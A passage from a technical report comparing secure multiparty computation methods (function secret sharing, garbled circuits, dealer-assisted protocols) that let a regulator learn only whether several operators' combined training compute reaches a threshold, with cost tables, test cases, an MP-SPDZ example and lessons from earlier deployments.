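A regulator could act as the dealer, since it has no figure of its own to protect, but it must then never see the servers' messages, even after the test. If it can later demand the servers' logs, it could recover the total from a stored copy of c. The servers should therefore delete c, and the dealer should delete r and the keys.

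Either server can also give c to the dealer. The two of them then learn S, but not the separate figures, because each server has only one random-looking share of each x_i. Collusion is more dangerous with the range checks, because the servers open every x_i under its own mask, so a dealer working with one server could recover all five operators' figures.

A dishonest dealer could also falsify the result without seeing any messages. If it made the keys for a mask 50,000 higher than the one it shared, the servers would test S against 1,050,000 units. A run of 1,040,000 would then pass as below the threshold, and neither server could notice, because each key hides the comparison point.

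Boyle and colleagues describe a defence against malicious servers, but it assumes that the dealer made the keys correctly. The dealer supplies a second pair of keys whose output is the answer multiplied by a secret random number. At the end, the servers check that the two outputs match. Making this check reliable modulo a power of 2 requires a larger ring. With 40 extra bits, both pairs of keys take about 59,000 bits, and a server that falsifies its output has about a 1 in 27 billion chance of passing the check.

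As with garbled circuits, the operators also have to authenticate the shares they send, because that check doesn't stop a server from changing its share of S before the masked opening.

### Making the keys without a dealer

The dealer can be a third computing server, if no two of the three collude, or trusted hardware, such as a protected area inside a processor. Otherwise, the two servers can make the keys together without either learning r. Each draws its own share of r, and they run a secure protocol that carries out the dealer's steps.

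The pseudorandom generator is the hard part, because the dealer calculates a correction word by expanding both servers' seeds on the hidden path, and the servers must not learn that path. They could evaluate the generator inside a secure protocol, such as one using garbled circuits. Boyle and colleagues estimate that this takes 2(ℓ + 1) secure AES evaluations, at about 200 KB each and a rate of 100 to 1,000 per second. For 32 digits, that is 66 evaluations, which take about 13 MB and between 0.07 and 0.7 seconds in total.

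Doerner and shelat found a way to keep the generator out of the secure protocol. Each server expands the whole tree locally, then XORs all its left seeds at each level, and does the same with the right seeds. The two servers have identical seeds off the hidden path, so when they compare their combined seeds, only the pair on the hidden path doesn't cancel. They need only a short secure computation to choose the left or right result.

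However, the number of nodes doubles with every extra digit. For 16 digits and one-bit outputs, each server makes about 131,000 AES calls, which take 0.36 milliseconds on one processor core, according to Boyle and colleagues. At the same speed, 32 digits would take about 24 seconds, and the seeds on the last level alone would fill 69 GB. Boyle and colleagues recommend the method for 16 digits or fewer.

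*Distributed Function Secret Sharing and Applications* (Xing, Li and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) extends this approach to comparison keys whose hidden point and set value are both additively shared. That suits the threshold test, where the servers hold the mask as two shares. Making one pair of comparison keys for ℓ digits takes 16ℓ + 7 offline rounds, or 263 for 16 digits.

Their general comparison uses two pairs of keys, because without a dealer nobody knows whether the mask has wrapped around. The servers find out by running a millionaires' protocol. They measured the following for the offline phase of one comparison:

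| Digits | Time on a local network | Time on a slower network | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 0.28 MB |
| 16 | 0.35 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 0.55 MB |
| 18 | 0.54 seconds | 10.6 seconds | 0.61 MB |

The slower network had a round-trip delay of 20 milliseconds, so most of that time went into waiting for messages. The online phase still took one round.

The traffic measured in the paper is much higher than its formula predicts. For one pair of comparison keys with 16 digits, the formula gives 36,092 bits, or 4.5 KB, but the measured figure was 0.277 MB, about 60 times as much. An operator planning a system should use the measured figure.

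The threshold test should need only one pair of keys even without a dealer, because the corrections for the mask cancel for every value of r. For 16 digits, Xing and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds for one pair on the local network and 4.6 seconds on the slower one. The scheme assumes semi-honest servers.

The regulator could also shorten the numbers by counting in units of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which makes T 5,000 and the running example's sum 4,950. A 16-digit ring gives the right answer for any sum up to 37,767 units, more than seven times T. If all five operators round down, the total falls by less than 0.1% of T, far less than the uncertainty in their estimates. An operator whose figure exceeds T can enter T instead, which leaves b unchanged and keeps the sum of five inputs within range.

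### More than two servers

The tree works because the two servers' values can cancel. With more servers, a group of colluding servers must still be unable to find the hidden point, and there is no equally simple way to make all the values cancel. Many schemes instead arrange the possible inputs in a grid. Their keys contain material for each row and column, so for 2^ℓ inputs, key size grows with 2^(ℓ/2) rather than ℓ. At ℓ = 32, that means a factor of 65,536 instead of 32.

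Most of this research concerns point functions, which output β at exactly one hidden input and 0 everywhere else. They suit private database lookups, but a threshold test needs a comparison function. Damie, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *DDH-based schemes for multi-party Function Secret Sharing*, survey both kinds. For point functions, they list efficient three-server schemes whose keys grow with ℓ, but for an arbitrary number of servers the choices are less attractive:

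- In 2015, Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai published a scheme that stays private if all but one of the servers collude. Its keys grow with 2^(ℓ/2) and also exponentially with the number of servers.
- Bunn and colleagues reduced the first factor to 2^(ℓ/4) in 2022 by assuming that fewer than half the servers collude, but the exponential factor remained. A second scheme of theirs avoids it and needs no limit on an attacker's computing power, with keys that grow with 2^(ℓ/2).
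- Goel and colleagues removed the exponential factor in 2025 without assuming an honest majority. However, their keys are larger than a shared table of every output.
- Krips and Pullonen-Raudvere, also in 2025, achieved keys that grow only with ℓ. Their security depends on two new mathematical assumptions, and researchers don't yet know how large the numbers must be to make those safe.

Two recent schemes are designed to have practical key sizes when a majority of the servers are honest. *Eliminating Exponential Key Growth in PRG-Based Distributed Point Functions* (Damie, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives each random seed to a group of servers just large enough to include at least one honest member. Its keys for point functions are up to three times smaller than those of the best earlier scheme, but they still grow with 2^(ℓ/2).

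The 2026 paper by Damie and colleagues reduces the growth to 2^(ℓ/3), or about 1,625 at ℓ = 32, and reports keys up to ten times smaller than existing ones. It relies on the long-studied decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that related powers are hard to recognise in certain mathematical groups. The servers' results must be multiplied instead of added, which limits further computation on them but should not matter when the regulator only has to read b.

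For comparison functions, the survey names only two earlier schemes that work with any number of servers: one by Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, and one by Kumar and colleagues based on Diffie–Hellman. The 2026 paper extends its own method to comparisons, again with growth of 2^(ℓ/3). The 2025 paper says its improvement also applies to comparisons, but it measures sizes only for point functions.

Point functions can also be combined to make a comparison. A three-digit binary number is below 110 (6 in decimal) exactly when it starts with 0 or with 10. In general, each 1 in the hidden point gives one such prefix, which a point function can test for. The dealer has to supply a key for every prefix length, including dummy keys where no test is needed, so that the servers can't tell which digits of the hidden point are 1. If the keys grow with 2^(ℓ/2), the whole set is about 3.4 times as large as the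 longest key.

The exponential factor is less serious for a yes-or-no question. In the 2015 scheme, it is q^((p−1)/2) for p servers and q possible output values. With five servers, the factor is 2^64 for 32-bit outputs, which rules the scheme out, but only 4 for one-bit outputs. For the borrow test on 31 bits, the growth formula then gives roughly 3 MB per key, before constant factors. That is much larger than 668 bytes, but manageable once a quarter.

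Adding servers makes it harder to reconstruct the operators' figures from their shares, but it doesn't solve the problem of the dealer. All five servers have to know c to evaluate their keys, so a dealer can learn c if any one of them reveals it.

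## Choosing a method by rounds, communication and trust

With function secret sharing, the servers exchange very little data once the inputs are known, but they need a dealer or a slow joint procedure to make the keys. A garbled circuit needs no dealer, but the two servers exchange about 2.5 KB per test. Lu, Kang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both drawbacks in *Efficient 2PC for Constant Round Secure Equality Testing and Comparison*. They report that their two-server protocol uses 384 bits of online traffic for 32-digit numbers.

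### Finding the first digit that differs

As in the garbled circuit, the servers need to determine whether the lower digits of their shares produce a carry. A carry occurs exactly when A's lower digits are at least 2^(ℓ−1) minus B's lower digits. A can compute the first quantity and B the second, so comparing them is again the millionaires' problem.

The protocol finds the highest position where the two numbers differ. For each position i, the servers calculate shares of

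s_i = 1 + (the number of differences from the top digit down to position i) − 2 × (1 if the digits at position i differ, otherwise 0).

This is 0 at the first difference and positive everywhere else. In the small example modulo 16, with shares of 9 and 5, A's lower digits equal 1 and B's equal 5, so the servers compare 1 with 8 − 5 = 3.

| | Digit worth 4 | Digit worth 2 | Digit worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
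| Server A's number, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Server B's number, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s_i | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A's digit at the first difference is 0, so A has the smaller number. But neither server may learn where that position is, so A tosses a coin and selects the positions where its own digit equals the result. A random permutation hides the positions of the selected entries from B, and a random multiplier hides every value except 0. A adds dummy entries so that B always sees the same number of entries.

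If the coin gives 0, A selects the positions worth 4 and 2, and B finds a 0 among the entries. This means that A's digit at the first difference equals the coin. B doesn't know the coin and A doesn't know what B found, so each has only a share of the answer. (The servers append an extra digit to each number to settle ties.)

Most of this arithmetic can use a small prime modulus, such as 37 for 32 digits, so each number takes only six bits. The 384-bit figure leaves out some smaller terms. The paper's full formula gives 466 bits, and its measured traffic comes to about 570 bits per comparison. The offline phase takes about 50,000 bits, mostly to prepare the secret permutation.

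Other protocols without a dealer trade rounds against communication differently. The protocol in Couteau's *New Protocols for Secure Equality Test and Comparison* (2016) relies only on oblivious transfer. Lu and colleagues' formulas for it give only 266 bits of online communication but 21 rounds for a 32-digit comparison. Nuida and Ohata's preprint *Efficient Two-Online-Round Secure Comparison in the Plain Model* (2026) reduces the online phase to two rounds. They report that, for 64-digit numbers, their protocol's total traffic is 25.7% of that of Lu and colleagues' protocol.

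### The costs side by side

The table shows how many rounds and bits of communication one threshold test takes in the running example, assuming that all parties are semi-honest. The bit counts are totals across all parties. They exclude the operators' delivery of their shares and, except in the first row, the final message to the regulator. The round counts include that message.

| Method | Parties | Who must not collude | Rounds | Online bits | Offline bits |
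|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the sum | 2 servers | The two servers | 1 | 64 | 0 |
| Tree with pairs, using edaBits | 5 operators | Any three operators | 7 | about 900 | about 11,000 |
| Two-round sign test by Wang and colleagues | 5 operators and a dealer | The dealer and any operator | 3 | about 42,000 | about 343,000 |
| Garbled circuit | 2 servers | The two servers | 3 | 20,256 | 32 oblivious transfers |
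| Garbled circuit made by a dealer | 2 servers and a dealer | Any two of the three | 3 | 4,128 | 12,160 |
| Function secret sharing | 2 servers and a dealer | Any two of the three | 2 | 64 | 10,752 |
| Function secret sharing with jointly made keys, 16 digits | 2 servers | The two servers | 2 | 32 | about 2.2 million |
| Lu and colleagues | 2 servers | The two servers | 4 | 466 | about 50,000 |
| Couteau | 2 servers | The two servers | 22 | 266 | 24,576 |

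Function secret sharing keeps the total hidden and uses the same 64 bits of online communication as opening the sum. However, it needs one extra round, advance preparation and a trusted dealer.

That trust makes it misleading to rank the rows by online bits. Function secret sharing uses 64 bits and the protocol by Lu and colleagues uses 466, but only because a third machine has done the hard part in advance. Operators who don't trust any such machine can't choose the row with fewer bits. Among the five-operator rows, the tree is private as long as no more than two operators collude, while the sign test protects an honest operator even if the other four collude.

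The offline column includes both calculated and measured figures. The 2.2 million bits for jointly made keys is the traffic Xing and colleagues measured, which was far above the amount given by their formula. Implementations of the other methods may also send more than their formulas give.

### Turning rounds into seconds

If each round takes 100 milliseconds, a test with two rounds takes 0.2 seconds. The six rounds of the tree without edaBits take 0.6 seconds, and the 15 rounds of Nishide and Ohta's 2007 comparison take 1.5 seconds. Sending the data adds little time. Even the garbled circuit's 20,256 bits take 2 milliseconds at 10 megabits per second.

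Round counts are only a rough guide to measured times, because the waiting time also depends on how the software sends its messages. Lu and colleagues ran batches of 100 comparisons on a simulated network with a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds. Their own three-round protocol took 402 milliseconds online. ABY, an older framework that combines secret sharing with garbled circuits, took 417 milliseconds, although the paper lists it at ten rounds. SIGMA, which uses function secret sharing with one online round, took 213 milliseconds.

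### Measured running times

For larger batches, Lu and colleagues' measurements show how much the offline phase matters. The table shows the time for 10,000 comparisons of 32-digit numbers between two semi-honest servers. They used a server with Intel Xeon Silver 4214 processors and 128 GB of memory. The simulated fast network ran at 20 gigabits per second with a round-trip delay of 0.01 milliseconds, and the slow one ran at 10 megabits per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds.

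| | Fast network, online | Fast network, total | Slow network, online | Slow network, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 0.011 s | 5.8 s | 0.48 s | 18.8 s |
| Garbled circuit with half-gates | 0.073 s | 0.073 s | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |
| ABY | 0.29 s | 0.65 s | 2.2 s | 9.3 s |

In the online phase, the new protocol was at least six times as fast as the garbled circuit. Including the offline phase, it was about 80 times slower on the fast network and four times slower on the slow one. Lu and colleagues argue that servers can do the offline work when idle. That is a good argument for a service that has to answer users immediately, but a regulator waiting for a quarterly result gains little from saving four seconds online.

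The times for the slow network look too short. The garbled circuits sent 14.82 MB, which takes about 12 seconds at 10 megabits per second, but the measured time was 4.5 seconds. The other two rows show a similar gap, so the connection was probably faster than stated. At the stated speed, the protocol by Lu and colleagues would take about 52 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested their dealer-assisted protocols on one machine with a 32-core AMD Threadripper processor and 251 GB of memory. They simulated a local network with a 1-millisecond delay and a speed of 10 gigabits per second, and a wide-area network with a 100-millisecond delay, a speed of 100 megabits per second and 1% packet loss. They report speedups of 1.79 to 19.4 times, but only over Rabbit, the 2021 protocol based on edaBits.

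The two-round protocol gave the largest speedup on small batches of 61-digit numbers over the wide-area network, but Rabbit was faster at that length on the local network. With 31-digit numbers and ten comparisons, the two-round protocol was 6.6 to 8 times as fast as Rabbit on the local network and 9.8 to 13.3 times as fast on the wide-area one. Its advantage disappears somewhere between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, because evaluating its polynomials takes a lot of local computation. A single threshold test needs far fewer comparisons than that, so it keeps the advantage.

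Wang and colleagues' tree with larger gates took 0.27 seconds to run 10,000 comparisons modulo 2^32 between semi-honest parties on the local network, while Rabbit took 0.75 seconds. On the wide-area network, the tree took 6.1 seconds and Rabbit took 13.3.

These times don't show whether Wang and colleagues' protocols are faster than those in the table above, because the machines and networks were different and a dealer prepared the random values. The paper also doesn't state how many parties took part or whether the times include the dealer's work.

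### One test a quarter or 10,000 a day

For one test a quarter, neither the amount of communication nor the number of rounds matters. The largest entry in the table is about 0.28 MB, and even 22 rounds take just over two seconds. Range checks on the five inputs add up to ten more tests, which can run in parallel. Secure comparison has also been used for larger jobs for years. Malten and colleagues cite a Danish sugar-beet auction from 2008 that found the market price by comparing the encrypted bids of 1,229 farmers.

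Suppose the regulator instead wants to test the combined compute of each of 10,000 customers every day. If the servers ran 10,000 six-round tests one after another, they would spend 6,000 seconds, or an hour and 40 minutes, waiting for messages. If they ran all the tests in one batch, the tests would share the same six rounds and the servers would again wait 0.6 seconds.

The amount of data grows with the number of tests but remains manageable. With function secret sharing, each customer needs one key pair for the threshold and five for the range checks. These total about 8 KB per customer, or about 81 MB a day for all 10,000 customers. The two-round sign test needs the most dealer-made material. With eleven tests per customer, the dealer would send about 4.7 GB a day, which would take about an hour at 10 megabits per second.

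If the servers make their function-secret-sharing keys without a dealer, time for the offline phase runs short first. Lu and colleagues found that this phase took just under eight minutes on the fast network for 10,000 comparisons of only 16 digits, but 58.6 hours on the slow one, far too long for a daily test. At 32 digits, it was too slow for them to measure. The time per comparison hardly fell in larger batches, so software that made many keys in the same rounds might do much better.

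With any of the other methods, collecting the inputs would probably be harder than the cryptography. Five operators would have to submit up to 50,000 figures a day and agree on which accounts belong to the same customer.

### What malicious security adds

All the costs so far assume that the parties follow the protocol. Wang and colleagues also measured their tree with protection against malicious parties, again for 10,000 comparisons of 32-digit numbers:

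| | Semi-honest | Malicious | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local network | 0.27 s | 1.1 s | about 4 times |
| Wide-area network | 6.1 s | 11.4 s | about 1.9 times |

The extra time goes into authentication. Each 32-bit share becomes a 64-bit share with a 64-bit code, and the parties check the codes when they open a number. If a check fails, they stop, so a malicious party can still prevent a result. The dealer must be semi-honest in both cases.

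For garbled circuits, the protocol in *Actively secure half gates with minimum overhead* has one-way traffic of 2κ + 5 bits per AND gate, or 261 bits instead of 256. The 31 gates of the running example would take only 155 more bits, but the servers also have set-up work to do, which probably outweighs the gates in such a small circuit. In schemes that send about one bit per gate, protection against malicious servers can double the traffic to two bits, according to *Authenticated BitGC for actively secure rate one 2PC*. The check that Boyle and colleagues propose for function secret sharing makes the keys about five and a half times as large.

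For a daily test of 10,000 customers, a fourfold increase might affect the choice of method. For a quarterly test it adds at most a few seconds, so the regulator has no good reason to avoid the increase by assuming that everyone will follow the protocol.

### Matching the method to the parties

Because every method is fast enough for a quarterly test, the regulator can start with the question of whom the operators trust.

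**When many operators distrust one another**, they can run the tree with pairs among themselves if they accept that no three of the five will collude. Otherwise, they can garble a circuit together or use authenticated shares like those that Wang and colleagues tested. Both methods can protect an honest operator from the other four, but they let any single operator stop the computation.

With **two credible servers**, a garbled circuit is the simplest choice. It needs no third party, takes three rounds and had the shortest total time in Lu and colleagues' tests. Their own protocol makes more sense when the answer is needed within a fraction of a second of the inputs arriving.

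**With a trusted dealer**, function secret sharing is the best fit for two servers, and the two-round sign test is the best fit for a larger group. In either case, the dealer should not be a regulator that can demand the servers' logs.

**Slow links.** The choice depends on whether the problem is delay or capacity. Long delays can justify sending more data to save rounds. The fixed-round protocol by Malten and colleagues takes four rounds instead of the tree's six, including the opening of b, but needs about twice as much offline data. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in their tree, where the best number of inputs per gate rose from five on the local network to eight on the wide-area one. Function secret sharing suits limited capacity because it sends the least data online, and the dealer can deliver the keys days earlier.

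**Large batches.** Tests run in a batch share the same rounds, so total traffic and local computation matter more. The garbled circuit did well here, while the two-round sign test loses its advantage. If only online time matters, the protocol by Lu and colleagues is a strong candidate, although function secret sharing was slightly faster for more than 100,000 comparisons on the slow network they tested.

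The regulator should prefer a method that an established library already supports, even if a newer one sends less data. Lu and colleagues ran their garbled circuits with EMP-toolkit, an open-source library. Wang and colleagues had to write their own code because MP-SPDZ, a widely used framework, lacked the offline functions that their protocols need. Public research code may never have been audited, and the protocol itself can be wrong. In their supplement, Wang and colleagues analyse an incorrect method for finding the leading digit from an earlier paper.

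## Running a reporting round and testing that it works

Suppose the five operators in the running example choose function secret sharing, with two computing servers, A and B, and a dealer. They also need a procedure that settles when the figures become final, who receives b and what happens to the leftover data. One round could run like this:

| Step | Who acts | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish the rule, T and the software | Regulator | The rule, the unit, T, the input limit and a hash of the program |
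| 2. Fix the figures | Each operator | Public commitments, plus the operator's private means of opening them |
| 3. Prepare the mask and keys | Dealer | A signed receipt from each server |
| 4. Distribute the shares | Each operator | A signed receipt from each server |
| 5. Check the ranges and compute | Servers A and B | The time, the program's hash and whether the checks passed |
| 6. Deliver b | Servers A and B | The regulator's signed record of b |
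| 7. Delete masks, keys and shares | Dealer and both servers | A signed statement from each |

With a garbled circuit, the two servers would do step 3 themselves by preparing oblivious transfers.

The hash in step 1 is a short fingerprint of the program. Each server checks it against the program it is about to run, so an honest server would notice if someone had swapped in a program that also outputs the total.

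Operators and servers don't have to be online together. In the Danish sugar-beet auction of 2008, bidders encrypted their shares and left them in a database. The organisers connected the servers to the database and to each other only after the deadline, according to Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*

### Fixing each figure with a commitment

A commitment lets an operator fix a number without revealing it. The operator hashes the number together with a long random string and publishes the hash. It can later open the commitment by disclosing the number and the string, and it can't feasibly find a different number that gives the same hash.

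Each operator commits to its two shares. Operator 1, with a figure of 310,000 units, might draw 2,500,000,000 as server A's share, which makes server B's share 1,795,277,296. The operator publishes one hash for each share. Each server then receives its own share and random string, and rejects them if they don't match the published hash. The two commitments fix operator 1's figure, although neither server knows it.

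Without the random string, anyone could recover both shares by hashing all 4.3 billion possible shares, which takes about seven minutes at ten million hashes per second.

If the regulator later audits operator 1, the operator has to reveal the figure it committed to and can't substitute one that fits its records better. But the commitment can't show that the figure is true.

Honest operators also make mistakes, so they should be able to replace their commitments until the deadline. A study of the gender pay gap in Boston collected payroll data from companies in the same protected way. Companies could correct and resubmit their spreadsheets during a session, which typically lasted two weeks (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024, *PETs in Practice*).

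### Sending the bit to the regulator alone

After step 5, each server holds a share of b. Each sends its share to the regulator over an encrypted connection. The servers don't send the shares to each other, because both would then learn the answer. Server A might send 1,200,000,000 and server B 3,094,967,296, each of which looks random on its own. The two shares add up to 2^32, which is 0 in the ring, so b = 0.

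In *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection*, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues use the same arrangement in a prototype for finding value-added tax (VAT) fraud. The servers send their shares of each company's risk score to the tax board. Only the board receives results, so another host can't tamper with the protocol to learn extra information from them.

A server could still falsify the answer by tampering with its share. If server B adds 1 to its share when b is 0, the regulator reads 1, which is a false alarm. If b is 1, the regulator reads 2 and would recognise the error. The parties therefore need the checks against malicious servers described earlier.

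A regulator that also acts as the dealer could learn far more than b from these two shares. It knows both keys, so it could evaluate server A's key on all 4.3 billion possible values of the opened number c and see which ones produce A's output share. That would usually leave only a few candidates for c, and therefore for S. To prevent this, the servers can agree on a fresh random number that nobody else knows. Server A adds this number to its output share and server B subtracts it from its own, which leaves b unchanged.

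### Which records would rebuild the sum

Several combinations of leftover records would give away the total:

| Records held together | What they reveal |
|---|---|
| Both servers' totals of the shares they received | S |
| Both servers' individual input shares | Every x_i, and S |
| The opened number c and the dealer's mask r | S |
| c and both servers' keys | S, because the two keys together reveal r |
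| The range checks' opened numbers and their masks | Every x_i, and S |
| All five operators' opened commitments | Every x_i, and S |

Since any two of the dealer, server A and server B can rebuild S, at least two of the three have to delete their records. Nobody can prove that they kept no copy, so a signed statement of deletion is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it. The software can help by never writing c or the shares to logs or backups.

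Deleting shares isn't enough if encrypted copies survive. In the Danish auction, three organisations each kept two of the three secret decryption keys on a password-protected USB stick. Any two sticks, with their passwords, could therefore unlock every bid in the database, even if someone had destroyed the third. Bogetoft and colleagues list the ability to rebuild a lost set of keys as an advantage, but it makes reliable deletion harder.

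In the Boston study, even fewer records were enough to recover a company's data. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues' *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* explains that Boston University's server held the masked figures and that the Boston Women's Workforce Council's public key protected the masks. Anyone with a copy of the server's data and the council's private key could recover every company's submission.

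For as long as an audit is possible, the operators should keep what they need to open their commitments. But a regulator that can make all five open them can also calculate S, so the rule should say when it may do so.

### When a party stops early

An operator that expects b to be 1 may try to stop the round before anyone gets the answer. It can do this by not submitting its shares, which cryptography can't prevent, but it can't stop the round once both servers hold them. The rule should treat a missed deadline as a breach of the reporting duty, so that an operator isn't better off staying silent than letting the round show that b is 1.

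The regulator shouldn't leave the missing operator out of the test. Suppose operator 5 has 95,000 units and the other four have 905,000, so the sum is exactly T. A test without operator 5 would give b = 0. A result of 1 from an incomplete round would still be valid, because operator 5's figure can't be negative. But if the regulator got 0 without operator 5 and then 1 with it, it would learn that the sum reaches T only with operator 5's units.

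The same problem arises when an operator's input fails the range check. Disqualifying that operator, as Burkhart and colleagues do with participants in their system, could hide the fact that the combined compute has reached the threshold. The servers should therefore stop the round and request a corrected figure.

A server may also stop, but it doesn't know b, so it can't choose to stop only when the answer is unwelcome. This protection disappears when the operators run the protocol themselves and open b to everyone, because the last to send its output share can read the others' shares, learn b and withhold its own. The operators can avoid this by sending their output shares directly to the regulator. In the tree protocol with five operators, any three output shares determine b, so two operators can't block the answer at that stage by withholding theirs.

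If a round fails, the parties should repeat it with the same committed figures and the same T, so that the regulator can't get a different answer, but with fresh masks and keys. The servers therefore have to keep their input shares until the regulator confirms that it has received b. Signed receipts help establish which server stopped if there is a dispute.

### Tests with known answers

Before anyone enters a real figure, the team should run the complete system on invented figures with known answers. In the running example, T is 1,000,000 units, the ring has 32 digits and no operator may enter more than 400 million. In the first three tests, operators 1 to 4 enter their usual figures, which add up to 905,000.

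| Test | Figures entered | Correct result | Fault that a wrong result could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of T − 1 | Operator 5 enters 94,999 | 0 | The program subtracts too small a threshold, or swaps 0 and 1 |
| Sum of T | Operator 5 enters 95,000 | 1 | The program tests "greater than" instead of "at least" |
| Sum of T + 1 | Operator 5 enters 95,001 | 1 | The program subtracts too large a threshold, or tests only for equality |
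| All zeros | Everyone enters 0 | 0 | The ring is too small, or data remain from an earlier run |
| One operator holds everything | One enters 1,000,000, the rest 0 | 1 | The program skips an operator, or tests operators separately |
| One operator holds T − 1 | One enters 999,999, the rest 0 | 0 | The program counts an operator twice |
| Largest permitted inputs | Everyone enters 400,000,000 | 1 | The sum wraps around and looks negative |
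| Input over the limit | One enters 400,000,001, the rest 0 | Rejected | The range check is missing or wrong |

The team should run the tests with a single operator's figure five times, with a different operator each time.

The first three tests can't replace the others. A program with a 20-digit ring would pass all three but fail the test with all zeros by returning 1.

In March 2018, an oversized input caused an error when nine companies used a version of the Boston system to pool figures on their spending with minority-owned businesses. One company's figure exceeded the system's limit of 2^32 − 1. Lapets and colleagues had to move the whole computation to a ring of 2^40 mid-session, rebuilding the shares without opening them. The error still revealed that this company's figure was above the limit, although anyone could have inferred that from its public earnings reports.

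Every run draws a new mask, so a program can pass a test once and fail it the next time. The team should therefore repeat each test many times. It can also build a version with an 8-bit ring and test each of the 256 differences with each of the 256 masks, which takes only 65,536 runs.

A program could give the correct answer in every test in the table and still send the total, S, to everyone, so someone has to inspect every point where the program reveals a number. The team should also disconnect each party at each step and try to rebuild S from the disks and backups after deletion.

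### The program in MP-SPDZ

MP-SPDZ lets a developer write the calculation in a language similar to Python and then run it with different protocols. The core of the threshold test is short:

```
n = int(program.args[1])    # number of operators
T = int(program.args[2])    # threshold in agreed units

total = sint(0)             # sint: a secret-shared integer
for i in range(n):
    total += sint.get_input_from(i)

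b = total >= T
print_ln_to(n, 'b = %s', b.reveal_to(n))
```

The operators are parties 0 to 4 and the regulator is party 5. `reveal_to` opens b only to the regulator, whereas `reveal` would open it to every party. A full program also needs range checks, and the commitments need separate software.

This simple version makes the regulator one of six computing parties. With the framework's basic Shamir protocol, any three of the six can rebuild the secrets, so the regulator would need help from only two operators. A better design connects the regulator as an outside client that receives only its output.

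In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Vulnerability Assessment using Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Cordova Niewold (2026) built a related program. Each simulated organisation enters four figures about its security weaknesses, which the program combines into a score. The program sets a group alert to 1 if at least k organisations score 500 or more.

That alert depends on how many organisations reach the threshold, not on their combined score. If it were used for compute with k = 2, it would fail the test in which one operator holds all the compute. The program also reveals the average score, the number of high scores and the maximum. In the run with five organisations, the average was 438.40, so anyone could multiply by five to get the total, 2,192. A developer adapting the program would have to remove those outputs as well as change the alert condition.

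Cordova Niewold checked the results against an ordinary calculation on the same synthetic data. This check is sensible, but synthetic data can lack a score exactly at the threshold. Every weight in the score is even, so no organisation could score 499 or 501. Mistakenly using "greater than" instead of "at least" would show up only if an organisation scored exactly 500.

All the parties ran on one computer with no simulated network delay:

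| Organisations | Time | Total data sent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 s | 0.13 MB |
| 5 | 0.03 s | 0.85 MB |
| 10 | 0.10 s | 4.5 MB |
| 25 | 1.2 s | 62 MB |
| 50 | 5.9 s | 475 MB |

A run with 100 organisations failed because the computer couldn't start enough threads. The program compares every organisation's score separately, so its traffic grows faster than it would with a single test on the sum. It is still fast enough for five operators.

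MP-SPDZ reads each party's private figures from an unencrypted text file in a folder called `Player-Data`. In a real round, each operator would have to protect or delete that file on its own machine. Otherwise the figures would remain readable there even after everyone had deleted the shares.

### What earlier systems show about practice

| System | Scale | Who ran the machines | Time | What it revealed |
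|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish auction, 2008 | 1,229 bidders | The sugar company Danisco, the growers' association and a research project | About 30 minutes | The price, and how much each bidder would trade at it |
| Boston wage study, 2017 | 114 companies with 166,705 employees | Boston University, with the council receiving the results | Typically two weeks for submissions | Combined pay data by gender, ethnicity and job level |
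| Estonian VAT prototype | Planned for 80,000 companies and 50 million transactions a month | Proposed: the tax board, a traders' association and a state registry centre | An estimated ten days per month of data | Risk scores, to the tax board only |

The Danish auction most resembles the regulator's problem. For a given price, its servers added up what all the bidders wanted to buy and sell, then compared the two hidden totals. They needed about 12 comparisons to find the right price among 4,000. They could publish each comparison's result because the final price implied it anyway. To settle the exact price, they also revealed some bids close to it.

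*Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, in ERCIM News, gives a time of about thirty minutes for the auction. Bogetoft and colleagues didn't time the real auction, because they thought it wrong to compute anything they hadn't told the bidders about. In their trials with random bids, decrypting the shares took longer than the comparisons once there were 500 bidders. The input from 1,229 bidders came to about nine million numbers, whereas a compute test has five.

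In Boston, organising the participants took more effort than the computing. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the project took two years to deploy, partly because companies had to understand the method before they would trust it with payroll data. The project's developers recommend small pilots with fictitious data. Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports that the council was still using the method for its 2023 measurement. Massachusetts has since chosen the university to extend the method across the state, according to the university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage*.

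The Estonian tax board never adopted its prototype. Bogdanov and colleagues tested it on generated data and estimated that a full system would need about 20,000 euros of hardware. The board was less worried about the cost than about the running time, which was ten days compared with three for its existing system. Its risk analysts also objected that they would have to show their fraud-detection methods to the organisations running the other servers. The board went ahead with an unencrypted system.

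Most of that objection doesn't apply to a compute regulator, because the threshold is already public. It would apply if the regulator wanted to keep a guard band secret so that developers couldn't plan around it. The regulator could enter the lower threshold as a private, secret-shared input, but the operators then couldn't directly check which threshold it had used.

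## What a regulator gives up by never seeing the total

Even when a reporting round works perfectly, the regulator receives only a 0 or 1 indicating whether the operators' combined compute reaches the threshold. How much the regulator loses by not seeing the total depends on what it would have done with it.

### Measuring the loss in bits

Information theory measures a message by the uncertainty it removes. Learning which of N equally likely values is correct removes log2 N bits. Suppose the regulator thinks the total S is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 0 to 1,999,999. Learning S would then give the regulator log2 2,000,000 bits, or about 20.9. Half of the possible values lie below T, so learning the threshold bit b gives exactly 1 bit and leaves a million possible totals.

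b carries less when the regulator can already guess it. If p is the chance that b = 1, the average information in b is

−p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

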